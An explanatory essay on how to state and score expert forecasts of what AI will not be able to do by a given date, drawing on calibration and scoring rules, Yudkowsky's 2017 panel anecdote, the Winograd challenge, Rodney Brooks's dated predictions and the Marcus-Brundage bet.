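# Asking AI Experts What AI Will Not Be Able to Do: Eliciting and Scoring Near-Term Impossibility Claims

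## What an impossibility claim is and how it is scored

An impossibility claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a forecast that no AI system will do a named task by a named date. An example is "No AI system will write a novel that wins the Booker Prize before 2029." Most forecasts about AI instead give the year in which machines will reach some milestone. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which were timelines of that kind. They also count negative forecasts as predictions, because they define a prediction as anything that constrains what a person expects of the future. For example, someone who accepts the conservation of energy does not expect a perpetual motion machine to work.

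Reliable claims of this sort would be useful because each would set an upper bound, with a stated confidence, on what AI will be able to do by a given date. A regulator could use one to decide which safeguards can wait a year, and a company could use one to decide which jobs it will still need people for. A claim about next year's AI also resolves next year. The most policy-relevant questions about catastrophic risk may take decades to resolve, as *Improving judgments of existential risk* points out, and by then it may be too late to act.

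Whether experts can actually supply such bounds is another matter, and nobody can judge it until the claims are precise enough to be wrong.

### The parts of a claim

A complete claim has four parts: the task, the deadline, the conditions and the probability. The conditions cover how much the attempt may cost, how much help people may give, and whether an unreleased model counts. The probability is the expert's confidence that the claim will hold, so 95% means the expert gives AI a 5% chance of doing the task in time.

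People leave most of this out in ordinary talk. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The company might count as having expanded when it announces the plan, when it gets permission to test, or when it carries its first fare, and these events are months apart. Resolution criteria remove this ambiguity by setting rules in advance for deciding whether the task has been done. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rulebook of the large forecasting site Metaculus, includes a check it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and answer the question with a definite yes or no.

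### Rewriting a vague claim

At the start of November 2026, a sceptic's claim that "AI will not do real mathematics soon" would have sounded fairly safe, at least for the hardest problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that a week earlier forecasters had still put the result at 2035.

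As worded, the sceptic's claim can't be judged right or wrong. The deadline is the easy part to fix, by changing "soon" to "before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027", which includes the time zone that Metaculus requires.

"Real mathematics" is harder. Metaculus advises writers to break a large theme, such as the decline of the United States, into several specific questions, and the same approach works here. One of the sceptic's claims might be that AI will not prove the Riemann hypothesis. That is narrower than what the sceptic meant, but other claims can cover the rest.

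Even "prove" has two meanings. The communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its mathematical library Mathlib certified Alpöge's proof as correct on 21 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not paid. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute's rules also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance. The proof therefore counts as a success under one rule but not yet under the other, so anyone writing a claim has to specify which rule applies.

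The Lean rule suits strangers better. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. But "checked in Lean" still needs explaining. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the program, set out four questions to ask of an AI-written proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof itself is valid.

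The question about the statement matters because Lean code can fail to state the intended theorem. The post gives two lines of Lean that seem to express Fermat's Last Theorem (no whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more) but are trivially false, since Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026 with Lean code attached, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result.

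For the Riemann hypothesis, all four answers were yes. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, two independent tools matched the theorem to the statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Outsiders did all this in about a day, without needing to understand the proof.

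None of this bears on how much of the work the AI did. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, insisted that AI alone had not produced the proof, and that it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

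If a claim sets no condition on human help, a sceptic can always defend it by saying that people made the discovery and used AI as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes this defence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has a scale that could help, running from level 0, where AI only performs the calculations that people request, to level 5, where nobody intervenes in the discovery. But someone who wasn't involved in the work could apply the scale only with a log of who did what. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes more generally that a checked proof establishes a formal result, while human contribution needs separate evidence.

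Release matters as well. The proof came from an unreleased Anthropic model, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, so a claim about publicly available systems would have survived it. A cap on cost works only if somebody publishes the bill. With all this settled one way or another, the sceptic's remark might read:

> With 97% probability, no AI system, released or unreleased, will prove the Riemann hypothesis before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027, at any cost and with any human help. The claim fails if by then someone has published a Lean proof of Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, at least two independently written checkers have accepted it, and its publishers credit an AI system with a step of the argument. If checks are still running at the deadline, Mathlib's maintainers decide within 60 days.

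This claim failed on 21 November at the latest. Alpöge's proof would not refute it if "People may help in any way" were replaced with "People may supply only the statement of the problem". Both versions are sensible, but an expert who would put 97% on one might put much less on the other.

The last sentence of the rewrite is there because a question can always go wrong. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that a body the question relies on may change its methods or leadership before the deadline. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has had to annul roughly 8% of its questions, even though people review them before they open.

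### Impossible, not yet possible, and not done

People mean different things by "AI can't do that". Sometimes they mean that no machine ever could. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement equivalent to "there cannot exist a proof of this statement". Nobody can score such arguments because they give no date, and they often rule out less than they seem to. Armstrong and Sotala discuss one by Bruce Edmonds, who built on theorems showing that no algorithm does better than average in every possible circumstance. Those theorems still allow an algorithm that beats every human in every situation a human would ever meet. For Lucas's argument, Armstrong and Sotala suggest a weaker, testable conclusion, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal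 with it.

"Not possible by 2028" means that no system in existence at the deadline could do the task, however hard anyone tried. Planners want to know whether that capability will exist, but observers see only whether some system did the task and the result became known.

A task can go undone because nobody makes a serious attempt at it. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level with no hardcoded knowledge. The yearly competition seemed to attract little interest, so the answer depended on whether anyone with money and competence would try, and hardly on how difficult the game was. A sceptic could have scored well on that question while being wrong about what the technology could do.

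Somebody may also have done the task and kept quiet. Bosse and colleagues found that "it did not happen" can be surprisingly hard to verify. Everyone would hear about a United States attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there wasn't one, but it is very weak evidence that five new names weren't added to a sanctions list. A lack of reports is probably also weak evidence that an unreleased model inside an AI company hasn't done a task.

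One verified success by the deadline therefore refutes "impossible", "not possible by the date" and "not done by the date", while a deadline that passes without one supports only the last. The lack of a success is better evidence that the feat was not possible by the date if many people badly want it done or it carries a large prize. Failure in a trial at the deadline, in which somebody gives the best available systems the task and a serious budget, would also strengthen that evidence.

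### Calibration and the two scoring rules

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, among all the events to which they gave probability *p*, a share *p* happened. If an expert makes a hundred impossibility claims at 95% confidence, about five should turn out to be false. An expert with no false claims was underconfident, and one with twenty was badly overconfident.

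Detecting overconfidence takes many claims. If an expert is 98% confident in each claim but AI has a 20% chance of doing each task, the chance that ten claims all hold is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A clean record on ten claims is therefore weak evidence that the expert's confidence was justified. This calculation also assumes the claims are independent. One strong new model can disprove several at once, which makes a short record even weaker evidence.

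Let *x* be the probability the expert gives to AI doing the task, and let *y* be 1 if AI does it and 0 if not. The claim's Brier score is (*x* − *y*)². Its logarithmic score is −ln *x* if AI does the task and −ln(1 − *x*) if it does not. Lower is better for both. Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared errors for every outcome, which doubles the Brier score on a yes-or-no question.

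Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Adjusting that number to look bold or careful worsens their expected score.

Suppose the true chance that AI does some task by the deadline is 20%, and three experts estimate it at 2%, 10% and 20%. The expected Brier score for the expert who said 2% is 0.2 × 0.98² + 0.8 × 0.02², or about 0.192.

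| Stated chance | Brier if AI does it | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if AI does it | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 0.192 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.170 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Nobody can beat a Brier score of 0.160 or a log score of 0.50 on average here, because the outcome is uncertain. Any excess comes from stating the wrong probability. For the Brier score, the excess is the squared gap between the stated and true chances, a result in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009). For the 2% expert, that is 0.18², or 0.032. This makes the expert's Brier score 20% worse than the best possible, while their log score is about 60% worse.

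The Brier and log scores differ more as the stated chance approaches zero. A Brier score on this scale cannot exceed 1, however confident the mistake, but the log score has no upper limit. Each time an expert halves the stated chance, the log loss if AI does the task rises by another 0.69. Moving from 2% to 0.1% raises the expected Brier score only from 0.192 to 0.200, but raises the expected log score from 0.80 to 1.38. At 0%, the expected Brier score is still 0.200, while the expected log score is infinite.

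Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of solar flare forecasts and found that the Korean Space Weather Agency's had an infinite average log score. A single flare on a day marked 0% is enough to produce this. The same agency scored better than Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log rule because, he wrote, it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgment he found unacceptable.

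The case for using the log rule to score impossibility claims is stronger than Selten allowed. A planner who is told 0.1% when an honest expert would have said 2% may drop a precaution because of that twentyfold error, which barely changes the Brier score. But under the log rule, one miss can outweigh years of good forecasts, so reporting both scores seems sensible.

### Safe claims and tight claims

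An expert could get a very good score under either rule by claiming that no AI system will move the Moon by 2028. A hundred more claims like this would make the expert look very well calibrated, but they would be useless. A bound therefore also has to be tight, meaning close to what AI can actually do at the deadline.

Statisticians met this problem in weather forecasting. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts by an ideal forecaster, who used everything knowable about the day, and by a "climatological" one, who gave the same broad long-run distribution every time. The standard calibration check did not distinguish the two. They recommended choosing the narrowest forecast among those that are calibrated. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the same tension in everyday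 estimates, where coarse answers are more likely to be right but less informative.

One way to reward both qualities is to ask for a number instead of a yes or no. Experts could name the length of job, in hours of skilled human work, that they are 95% sure AI will not exceed by the deadline. That figure is a 95% quantile, which has its own proper scoring rule. The expert loses 0.05 points for each hour the bound is too high and 0.95 for each hour it is too low. If the true figure is 40 hours, an expert who said 45 loses 0.25 points and one who said 30 loses 9.5. An expert who said 1,000 loses 48, far more than the one who said 30, even though the 1,000-hour bound was correct.

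A yes-or-no claim can only be made tight through the choice of task. Parallel Forecast gives the example of asking whether global spending on AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020. That question interested no one, but thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that estimates should be useful to the people who base decisions on them. Those people learn most from the easiest task that AI will still fail to do. Yudkowsky asked a conference panel for such a task in 2017, when he requested the least impressive feat that the panellists were very confident AI could not manage within two years.

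## The case that experts cannot say what AI will not do

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalls a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He says most of the famous researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident was more than two years away.

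After a silence, two panellists answered, sounding less sure than they had about AGI. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a kind of pronoun puzzle on which a recent result had been "in the 50, 60% range", and was quite confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90% in two years, "regardless of the techniques people use".

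Yudkowsky argued from the episode that the experts were confident AGI was decades away without having any model of progress, even a bad one. If he is right, a planner who wants an upper bound on next year's AI gains little by asking the people who build it. MIRI, the research institute where he works, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), so the deadline for both answers passed long ago.

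### How the two answers turned out

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gets half of them right, and people usually get more than 90%. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the puzzles as a test in 2010 because solving them seemed to take common sense.

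The essay does not name the conference, so the deadline has to be inferred. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme of a meeting at Asilomar, California, that fits the essay's account well. The meeting had an eight-person panel on human-level AI on 7 January 2017. The panel included Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, whom Yudkowsky remembers being in the room, and Yudkowsky appears in the group photograph. If this was the conference, the deadline fell in early January 2019.

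Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, traced the results over the years:

| When | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 related pronoun puzzles |
| 2017 | 70% | Altered version of the standard set |
| 2018 | 63.7% | Standard set of 273 |
| February 2019 | 70.7% | Standard set |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Standard set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | New schemas in a true-or-false format |
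| November 2019 | 90.1% | Standard set |

The 2017 result is probably the one Yudkowsky cites as a sign that the panellist should be getting nervous. He links to a paper that reports a score of 70% and could have been submitted within 44 days of the conference. But altered versions of the set were usually hand-picked subsets, and another 2017 system with the same lead author scored only 52.8% on the standard set, barely better than chance.

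The claim held. At the deadline, the best score on the standard set was 63.7%, and even the more favourable figure of 70% was well short of 80%. AI passed 80% five months after the deadline on the true-or-false version and ten months after it on the standard set, so a deadline one year later would have made the claim false. If "quite confident" meant 95%, the panellist's Brier score is 0.0025, which is excellent.

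The claim held only narrowly, though. If the panellist had repeated it when the essay came out, with a new deadline in October 2019, the June result would have refuted it on the true-or-false version, and it would have held on the standard set by only a few weeks.

An expert can be right that machines lack an ability and still be wrong that they will fail a task, because somebody may find a way to do the task without that ability. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to build the challenge, concluded that AI had beaten it without acquiring the common sense they had meant it to measure. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned them in 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques". The researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system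 to do much better than chance.

The dishwasher answer is harder to score because it doesn't specify whose kitchen it is, how many plates there are, or how many attempts the robot gets. Lifting familiar cups from a familiar rack in a laboratory is much easier than emptying a stranger's dishwasher every evening. If the claim means the harder task, it was almost certainly true in January 2019 and would have remained true for years afterwards.

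Household robots have improved considerably since then. In January 2026 the robot maker Figure released a film of its humanoid robot unloading a dishwasher into kitchen cupboards with nobody controlling it. That would refute the claim if someone made it today without conditions. But one filmed success in a kitchen the company chose is weak evidence about how many plates a robot would break in ordinary homes.

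On a fair reading, both of the panel's claims held. This is a respectable result for improvised answers, but two claims are a very small sample. Even if each claim had only a 50% chance of holding, both would hold a quarter of the time.

### From a silence to "no model"

Yudkowsky's argument is about how hard it had been to get any answer at all, and it doesn't depend on the answers being wrong. He granted in the essay that the Winograd claim had survived so far.

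An expert who knows enough to say what ten more years of research will not produce should also be able to rule out a great many feats over two years, since two years of research will produce much less. Such an expert should have some examples ready, but the panellists had none. On Yudkowsky's reading, they had been saying what a sober scientist says about AI hype, and they consulted their own understanding of the field only when he asked his question, then found that it ruled out very little.

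He also explains why even a good researcher's understanding would rule out so little. Breakthroughs come from whoever knows the most, so an expert outside the leading project may be years behind without realising it. Tools also improve so quickly that, by his estimate, one graduate student can do in a week what the entire research community could barely do five years earlier. The difficulty of a task today is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty in two years. As further evidence that the long-range dates are uninformative, he cites a survey in which a change of wording moved the researchers' forecast for full automation by 77 years.

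Being confident that AGI won't arrive within ten years doesn't help someone answer Yudkowsky's question about the next two. That person must be at least as confident that AGI won't arrive within two years, but AGI is the most impressive feat, and Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive one that AI won't achieve in that time. A parent can be sure that a five-year-old won't be a surgeon at fifteen without knowing the easiest thing the child will be unable to do at seven.

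His question also takes work to answer. An expert has to decide whether "very confident" means 90% or 99%, think of many feats, estimate the chance of each, discard those that are too likely, and pick the least impressive of the rest. Even someone with an excellent model of AI progress might want an hour to do this, so a pause followed by a tentative answer is roughly what one would hope to see from an expert who is thinking about the question.

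Panellists also have reason to avoid answering in front of an audience. A claim that holds earns them no credit, because the feat sounded easy and nothing happened, while a claim that fails could be held against them for years. Yudkowsky jokes that nobody dared to name anything insufficiently impossible in front of Hassabis, because he would have had DeepMind do it. Public impossibility claims do have this problem, since naming a feat can make it more likely to happen.

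And all of this is one anecdote, told from memory by one side of the argument.

The most interesting objection comes from a reply to Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need 20 rolls, and just before the 1 comes up, they still correctly expect to need 20 more. If each roll is a year and the 1 is a breakthrough, the chance of no breakthrough is 0.95², or about 90%, over two years and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, over ten. An expert who knew only the number of sides could say "not within two years" with 90% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, but would say the same thing right before the breakthrough. Being wrong at that point therefore does not prove that a forecaster had no model.

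The expert still needs to know the number of sides, and this supports Yudkowsky's case because nobody can count the sides for a particular AI feat. An expert who assumes 20 sides when there are four will state a 90% chance that the feat won't happen within two years, when the real chance is 0.75², or about 56%. Only a long record of scored claims would expose the error, and the panellists had apparently never made such claims.

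Yudkowsky is also less absolute about short deadlines than about long ones. He calls the two-year problem hard and the ten-year problem "laughably hard". He thinks confident timing is rarely possible beyond a year or two, so claims about next year's AI are at the edge of what he rules out. Still, the panel did not give planners a useful list of bounds, whether the panellists lacked a model or were only afraid to use it in public.

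### Misses before 2017

Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who were as close to the work as anyone. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

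Only Fermi gave a probability. His miss has a Brier score of 0.81, but one miss at 90% confidence is weak evidence of overconfidence. A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky chose these cases because they were misses. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it was, and he doesn't count how often the doubters were right.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had already turned this kind of story into a law in 1962. According to Clarke, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says something is impossible is very probably wrong. His law suffers from the same selection bias. It also concerns claims without a deadline, which can be refuted in any year but never confirmed. A claim with a deadline can be confirmed once the deadline passes. So even if Clarke was right about "impossible", it would not follow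 that scientists are usually wrong about "not by 2028".

Armstrong and Sotala avoided relying on hand-picked stories by analysing all 95 timelines in their database. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these followed much the same pattern. Experts often differed from one another by fifty years. This did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala, because research on expertise has found that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and predicting when someone will first build a human-level AI is not that kind of task.

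This is good evidence that experts cannot date human-level AI, but much weaker evidence that they cannot say what AI will *not* do. The 15 failed predictions were all too early, so a sceptic who rejected every one would have been right each time. Experts also get feedback on claims about next year much sooner than on claims about 2045.

Another passage in the same paper supports Yudkowsky's case better. Armstrong and Sotala thought that flashes of insight were much harder to predict than the results of steady work, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example. They wrote that its age hinted that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". In 2012 that was correct. The same reasoning would have given the same answer in October 2026, with slightly more confidence because the hypothesis was older, a month before Alpöge and Claude proved it. But anyone who had used it to make a new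 claim for each year from 2013 to 2026 would have been right 13 times and wrong once. Whether this is a good record depends on how confident the claims were and how much the planner stood to lose if the last one was wrong.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an ambitious early attempt to say what computers could not do. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) sorted intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them. He thought the other two required human abilities such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the accidental. Significant progress in those two areas, he argued, would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

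Dreyfus was reacting to experts who had made the opposite mistake of predicting too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus observed that, with two years left, no program could play even amateur chess. A computer did not beat the world champion until 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline, when Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.

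Dreyfus's remark about amateurs was out of date within two years. In 1967 Dreyfus, who described himself as a rank amateur, lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt, in a game that *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) goes through move by move. The loss did not refute his remark, which described the state of chess programs in 1965.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still found Dreyfus's paper astonishingly prescient for 1965, and often right for the right reasons, especially about the trouble computers would have with ambiguous language. But he pushed his predictions too far, writing that "the boundary may be near" and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014 ordinary digital computers could beat every human at chess, produce understandable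 translations of most texts, and win *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. Dreyfus would have done very well if he had limited his claims to what computers would not do by 1970, rather than what no digital computer could do.

Nobody in 1965 had much reason to believe him, either. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, he was an outsider with no background in AI. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, included some of the world's leading computing experts, and they had hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. By every reasonable measure, they should have been more reliable forecasters than he was. Some people can evidently make good negative forecasts about AI, but that doesn't help a planner who cannot tell in advance who they are.

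### The same question about GPT-4

*Interesting AI models*, an essay on the blog Nintil, observes that it is easy to theorise about what AI will or won't do by some unspecified date, and much harder to bet that "By 2026, AI won't be able to do X". A few people have tried. In August 2022 a LessWrong user revived Yudkowsky's question by asking *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. OpenAI released GPT-4, its next language model, seven months later. The respondents were forum users, many of them probably not AI researchers, so their answers are better evidence about the difficulty of the question than about the skill of experts. But they could take as long as they liked and did not have to answer on a stage.

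One answer in the GPT-4 thread is close to a proper claim. Its author was about 90% confident that if GPT-4 were given only the rules of an unfamiliar board game about as complex as chess, it would play worse than an average person who had learned the game the same way. This was probably correct, since GPT-4 sometimes made illegal moves even in chess, which its training data covered extensively. If so, the prediction's Brier score is 0.01, but confirming it would require inventing a game and comparing GPT-4's play with that of human beginners.

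A respondent in another thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of*, wrote that the model would not know which of several replies about helicopter efficiency was best, or whether any of them would improve efficiency at all. The claim probably failed if "know" means picking the better reply more often than chance, since researchers were soon using GPT-4 to grade other models' answers. No test could settle the claim if "know" means something deeper. Another user pressed the respondent to be more specific, which nobody did with the 2017 panel. The user posed a simpler question, about whether wind changes how soon a ball thrown from a tall building lands, and asked what claim the respondent would bet on at two to one.

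A companion thread approached the bound from the other side, asking *What's the most impressive thing that GPT-4 could plausibly do*. "Plausibly" meant about a 5% chance, so an answer amounts to an impossibility claim at 95% confidence. One respondent suggested that the 5% level might include "nontrivial brainstorming advice on graduate-level research questions". Many graduate students would say that GPT-4 gave them such advice. By their judgement, this part of the claim failed, and a 5% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90. But the claim included no test for "nontrivial", so a sceptic could still dispute that judgement.

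The blogger Nostalgebraist was tempted to answer the original question with "Morse code", which seemed a very safe guess because no earlier GPT model could read Morse and doing so is unimpressive. Nostalgebraist decided against it because, as *GPT-4 prediction* explains, the order in which these models acquire abilities has little apparent relation to how hard the tasks feel to people. GPT-3, for example, needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a highly skilled translator. The decision was probably wise, since GPT-4 could handle short messages in Morse. Yet in the post's full title, Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would not be very useful, a much broader claim than the one about Morse code, which anyone could have checked in a minute.

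## The case that sceptics' dated forecasts hold up

A few sceptics have publicly predicted what AI and robots will not be able to do by specific dates, which the 2017 panel struggled to do. The best known are Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI. Both argue that their forecasts have held up better than those of the executives they criticise. If they are right, planners can take upper bounds on AI progress from forecasts that have already been published.

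### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means something will not happen before 2028, "BY 2028" means it will happen by then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050. A NET date is therefore an impossibility claim with a deadline, although Brooks attaches no probability to it.

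Brooks's latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, appeared in mid-2026. In it he judged seven predictions before their dates, leaving 19 open. The table counts the dates he has settled for driverless cars, robots and conversational AI, and leaves out spaceflight, electric car sales and the opinions of journalists and investors. A date counts as held if Brooks reports no success before it.

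| Subject | Dates settled | Held | Missed or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Robots | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Conversational AI | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the predictions in the "held" column were judged correct before their deadlines, including two about robots. Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that no robot in regular use would carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He declared both correct 18 months early because nobody had shown a robot reliably doing even one of the care tasks, and he had seen no plausible demonstration of the delivery. His reasoning is sensible, but predictions judged early are still forecasts because their deadlines had not passed.

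Another of Brooks's early calls is that driverless taxis will not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. This is a simple model of progress that gives a clear answer, and Yudkowsky thought the 2017 panel had no such model.

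The disputed date also concerns Waymo. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he predicted. He does not count this as a miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He has added a category for cases like this, which he calls "hemming and hawing".

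Brooks has a point about what people meant by "driverless" in 2018. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos blocked junctions while they waited for a human to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But his original prediction did not mention remote help. Anyone who concluded from it that San Francisco's taxi drivers would face no competition from services like Waymo until 2032 was badly misled, so it seems fair to score it as a miss. To his credit, Brooks now counts services with remote help towards the 50 cities, which makes that claim easier to refute.

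So 12 of the 13 dates for cars and robots, or 92%, have held or probably will. If Brooks meant each date to carry about 90% confidence, he is well calibrated. But the predictions amount to fewer than 13 independent tests, because most of those about cars depend on the same technology. Brooks is also grading himself, and a stricter judge might question his claim that no restricted driverless taxi service would start in a major city before 2021, since Waymo opened one to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

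Several of the bounds were also loose. Brooks could have claimed in 2018 that no robot would reliably do even one of the care tasks by now, and he would still have been right. Although readers took him for a pessimist, he says his predictions were a little too optimistic overall. For someone deciding which precautions can wait, expecting capabilities too early is safer than expecting them too late.

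Brooks has made almost no dated predictions about language models. The closest is his prediction that a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and deployed in 2025. He judges the deployment date too optimistic because language models still lack a proper lasting memory. ChatGPT began drawing on users' past conversations in 2025, so a more generous judge might say he got it right.

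He also predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. This is generous, since language models are a form of deep learning. None of his dated predictions from 2018 rules out a computer writing working code, passing an exam or proving a theorem, so a planner can't judge from his record whether he would have forecast those well.

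His newer predictions, for the decade to 2036, will be harder to score. One is that robot dexterity in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands.

### Marcus's ten tasks for 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet about software with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

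At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so his acceptance is no evidence that he is 95% confident in an impossibility claim. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promise to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result only changes which charity gets the money.

The bet's terms are better than most. The judges will ask whether each task is feasible at modest cost, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has bothered to do it. This avoids the problem with the Angry Birds question, where a lack of interest could look like a lack of ability. The system may be partly tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly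 to keep the bet from depending on advances in hardware.

The positions below are provisional because the judges will rule after the deadline. Two of these positions draw on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, which in January 2025 also listed forecasts for similar tasks with a 2030 deadline.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it with nothing invented | Open. One invented detail could fail it |
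| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible. Metaculus forecasters gave a similar task 99% |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no obvious inventions | Probably feasible for one article. Reliability is in dispute |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open. "Almost any" is demanding |
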